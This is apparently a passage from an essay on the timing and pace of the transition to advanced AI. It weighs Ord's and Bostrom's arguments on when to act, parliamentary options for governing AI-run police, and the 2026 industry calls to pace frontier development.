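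All of this concerns dates rather than pace. Forethought's scenarios are defined by when companies automate AI research, and the note claims only that progress after that point is *likely* to be slower if the date is later. Some of its reasons depend on the date, such as the state of China's chip industry and the number of extra years for research. Others depend on pace, such as how much warning institutions get. Companies might automate AI research in 2027 while firms and governments take another thirty years to hand over most of their work to AI. Institutions might then get much of the warning that the note predicts for later dates, while American companies still lead. The note gives no estimate for that combination.

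### What can wait?

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. He compared looking into the future to being nearsighted, since distant problems are harder to see clearly. Work on a specific problem is therefore often worth more once the problem is closer. Somebody who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger came from something else, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

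Other work is more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, before it trains hundreds of people in the wrong speciality. Skills, political influence and money can serve whatever purpose later turns out to matter, and an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction was ten times as valuable as it would be later.

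He expected most of the risk from AI to come at least 25 years later. If it comes sooner, his conclusion is weaker, because skills and movements have less time to grow.

Pace matters more directly for work that has to be done in stages, one after another. Suppose a country needs two years to pass a law creating an inspectorate, two to hire engineers, and two for them to learn the job. In a forty-year transition, it can wait to begin until AI has visibly started to take over work, when it knows more about what to inspect. In a three-year transition, it has to begin at least three years before the transition does to finish by the end. Ord was least certain about this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

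*Which questions can't we punt*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the case for waiting further. It would "punt" questions such as how to divide up galaxies, leaving them to people who will later have much better AI tools. The post guesses that capacity for research on AI strategy will be a hundred times as large in about five years, though this could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15 years. It recommends working now on what people need to know sooner, including which checks and balances will fail as AI takes on a larger role and which early choices will be hard to reverse.

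In a reply, Ord agreed that this matters but thought it should only lower a question's priority, not rule the question out. If there is a 50 per cent chance that later AI systems will do a hundred times as much work on a question before an answer is needed, today's work on it keeps about half its value. If the chance is 90 per cent, today's work keeps about 11 per cent. He doubted that the chance would often exceed 90 per cent, because the people who need an answer might lack access to the best tools or need it earlier than expected, or AI might improve at engineering much faster than at philosophy.

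One of the post's authors replied that people before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that far more capacity to think about space strategy would exist before anyone went to the moon. But the moon landing came roughly two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began, so the analogy fits a gradual transition much better than a sudden one. If the chance of timely help is 90 per cent in a gradual transition and 50 per cent in a sudden one, today's work on a late question is worth over four times as much in the sudden case.

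Another commenter pointed out that some preparations need more than thought. Better AI advice won't instantly produce a network of sensors for detecting new diseases, or a coalition of governments that trust one another. A third defended early work on the welfare of AI systems, because it might stop bad norms from locking in. That argument depends on early norms lasting, which would be harmful if researchers today chose the wrong ones.

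### Four things a parliament could do

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, thinks it is too early to write detailed policies for superintelligence, since nobody knows enough about the systems, their risks or the governments that will face them. He would rather make sure governments can still make good decisions later, for example by preparing for job losses and helping officials understand AI. His argument assumes that a significant period, probably years, will separate the widespread use of human-level AI from superintelligence, and he says it doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion.

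There are other options besides a detailed policy and a capable government. Suppose a country expects AI to run much of its police force and wants to prevent any leader from turning the police against opponents. Parliament could require two officials to approve every arrest by a machine. It could pass the same rule but review it every five years. It could create an inspectorate with its own engineers and the power to write new rules. Or it could move command of the police from the president to a committee that includes the opposition.

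| Action | Three-year transition | Forty-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Probably stays in force, but may not fit the new systems | Parliament can improve it, and opponents can work around it |
| Rule with five-yearly reviews | The handover comes before the first review | Up to eight reviews |
| Inspectorate | Can respond in weeks if it already has staff | Can keep learning, but later governments can replace its directors |
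| New command | May determine who controls the police at the handover | Several later governments can reverse it |

It is good for the detailed rule to last only if parliament got it right. Suppose the rule does one unit of good a year if it is right and one unit of harm if it is wrong, and parliament is 60 per cent sure that it is right. Over forty years, its expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40, or 8 units. Suppose also that a single review after five years has an 80 per cent chance of repealing the rule if it is wrong and a 10 per cent chance if it is right. The expected value rises to about 17 units, even though the rule is less likely to last.

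If parliament is 95 per cent sure, the same review lowers the expected value from 36 to 34 units. In this example, the review is worthwhile if parliament is less than about 89 per cent sure, however long the rule would otherwise last. It is hard to judge even whether a decision's long-run effects are good, so few detailed rules about AI deserve that much confidence, though a simple ban on secret instructions in police systems might.

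In a sudden transition, the main weakness of the five-yearly review is that it may come too late to correct anything. Parliament could instead schedule the review for when machines make a tenth of all arrests. The review would then come early in a sudden transition and later in a gradual one, provided somebody counted the arrests honestly. Parliament would also have to decide whether the rule lapses or continues if it is too busy to hold the review. The country could accidentally lose a good safeguard if the rule lapses, or keep a mistake if it continues.

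An inspectorate can correct its own rules without waiting for parliament, so it seems the best of the four options for someone who doesn't know the pace. But it has to last as an organisation while its rules change, and it will help in a sudden transition only if it already has competent staff when the transition starts. In a gradual transition, the greater danger is that a later government will turn it to a different purpose.

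The new command benefits most from being durable, but it could also do the most lasting harm. If the opposition still has seats on the committee at the handover, no single leader can decide what orders the AI police will obey, and that could matter long after people have forgotten the two-signature rule. However, two large parties might use the committee to keep a third out of power permanently. Regular elections for the seats would make that easier to correct, so the country would care more about keeping the elections than about keeping any particular division of seats.

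### Buying time

People can also try to change the pace. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and weren't yet asking anyone to slow down.

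The signatories said that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. The signatories wanted time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which mostly means making new decisions rather than protecting old ones. But an international body able to slow AI everywhere would itself be a major change in who holds power, and governments might find it hard to abolish.

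In early September, sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They want the companies to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems, which could take any number of years.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan, in which each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked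 progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Altman agreed with Amodei. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If Musk is right, a slowdown might delay the spread of AI through the economy while the companies' private systems kept improving. That would give courts and parliaments more time but also widen the gap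 between company insiders and everyone else.

Amodei wanted the time for technical work, and two years is enough to revise many training methods, but it would do less for laws. If the slowdown stretched a three-year transition to five years, a law's chance of lasting until the handover would fall from 0.91 to 0.86 in the survival formula's top row, where only the number of years matters. In the bottom row, where compressed change does disproportionate damage, the chance would rise from 0.51 to 0.67. The slowdown could therefore make present laws slightly less likely to survive or considerably more likely to, depending on which row is closer to the truth.

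Slowing down might also not lengthen the transition. If companies slow down before AI's share of work starts to climb, the transition may just start and end two years later. If they keep buying chips in the meantime, progress could be even faster once they speed up again.

In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei meant them as a minimum and opposed letting federal law broadly override state laws. Under his approach, New York's and California's AI laws would stay largely in place, and those states could strengthen them. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful companies can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a year or two may not be enough.

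### When is waiting worth it?

Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long to wait before launching superintelligence. It considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

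Waiting can still be better than launching now, because safety research may reduce the risk. Suppose it cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year. In the model, the best delay is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would reduce it by only about two percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths from other causes during that year. If safety research instead halves the risk every year, the best delay from a 50 per cent starting risk is only 3.9 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 3 per cent.

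These results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. A law or a dictatorship that lasts a million years counts in the model only through its effects on people already alive. Someone who also cares about everyone born later would probably accept a much longer delay to avoid a permanent mistake.

For many of the settings he tried, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Moving quickly would leave less time to revise present laws before AGI arrives. The pause would then let people revise them with the finished system in front of them, when they would know most about what needed changing. But a pause of eight months would be too short to amend Norway's constitution, because an amendment requires a general election between the proposal and the vote. An existing inspectorate could do much more in that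 time.

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, the company that built the system might keep using it in private while everyone else waited. To prevent that, a country would need inspectors inside the company before the pause began.
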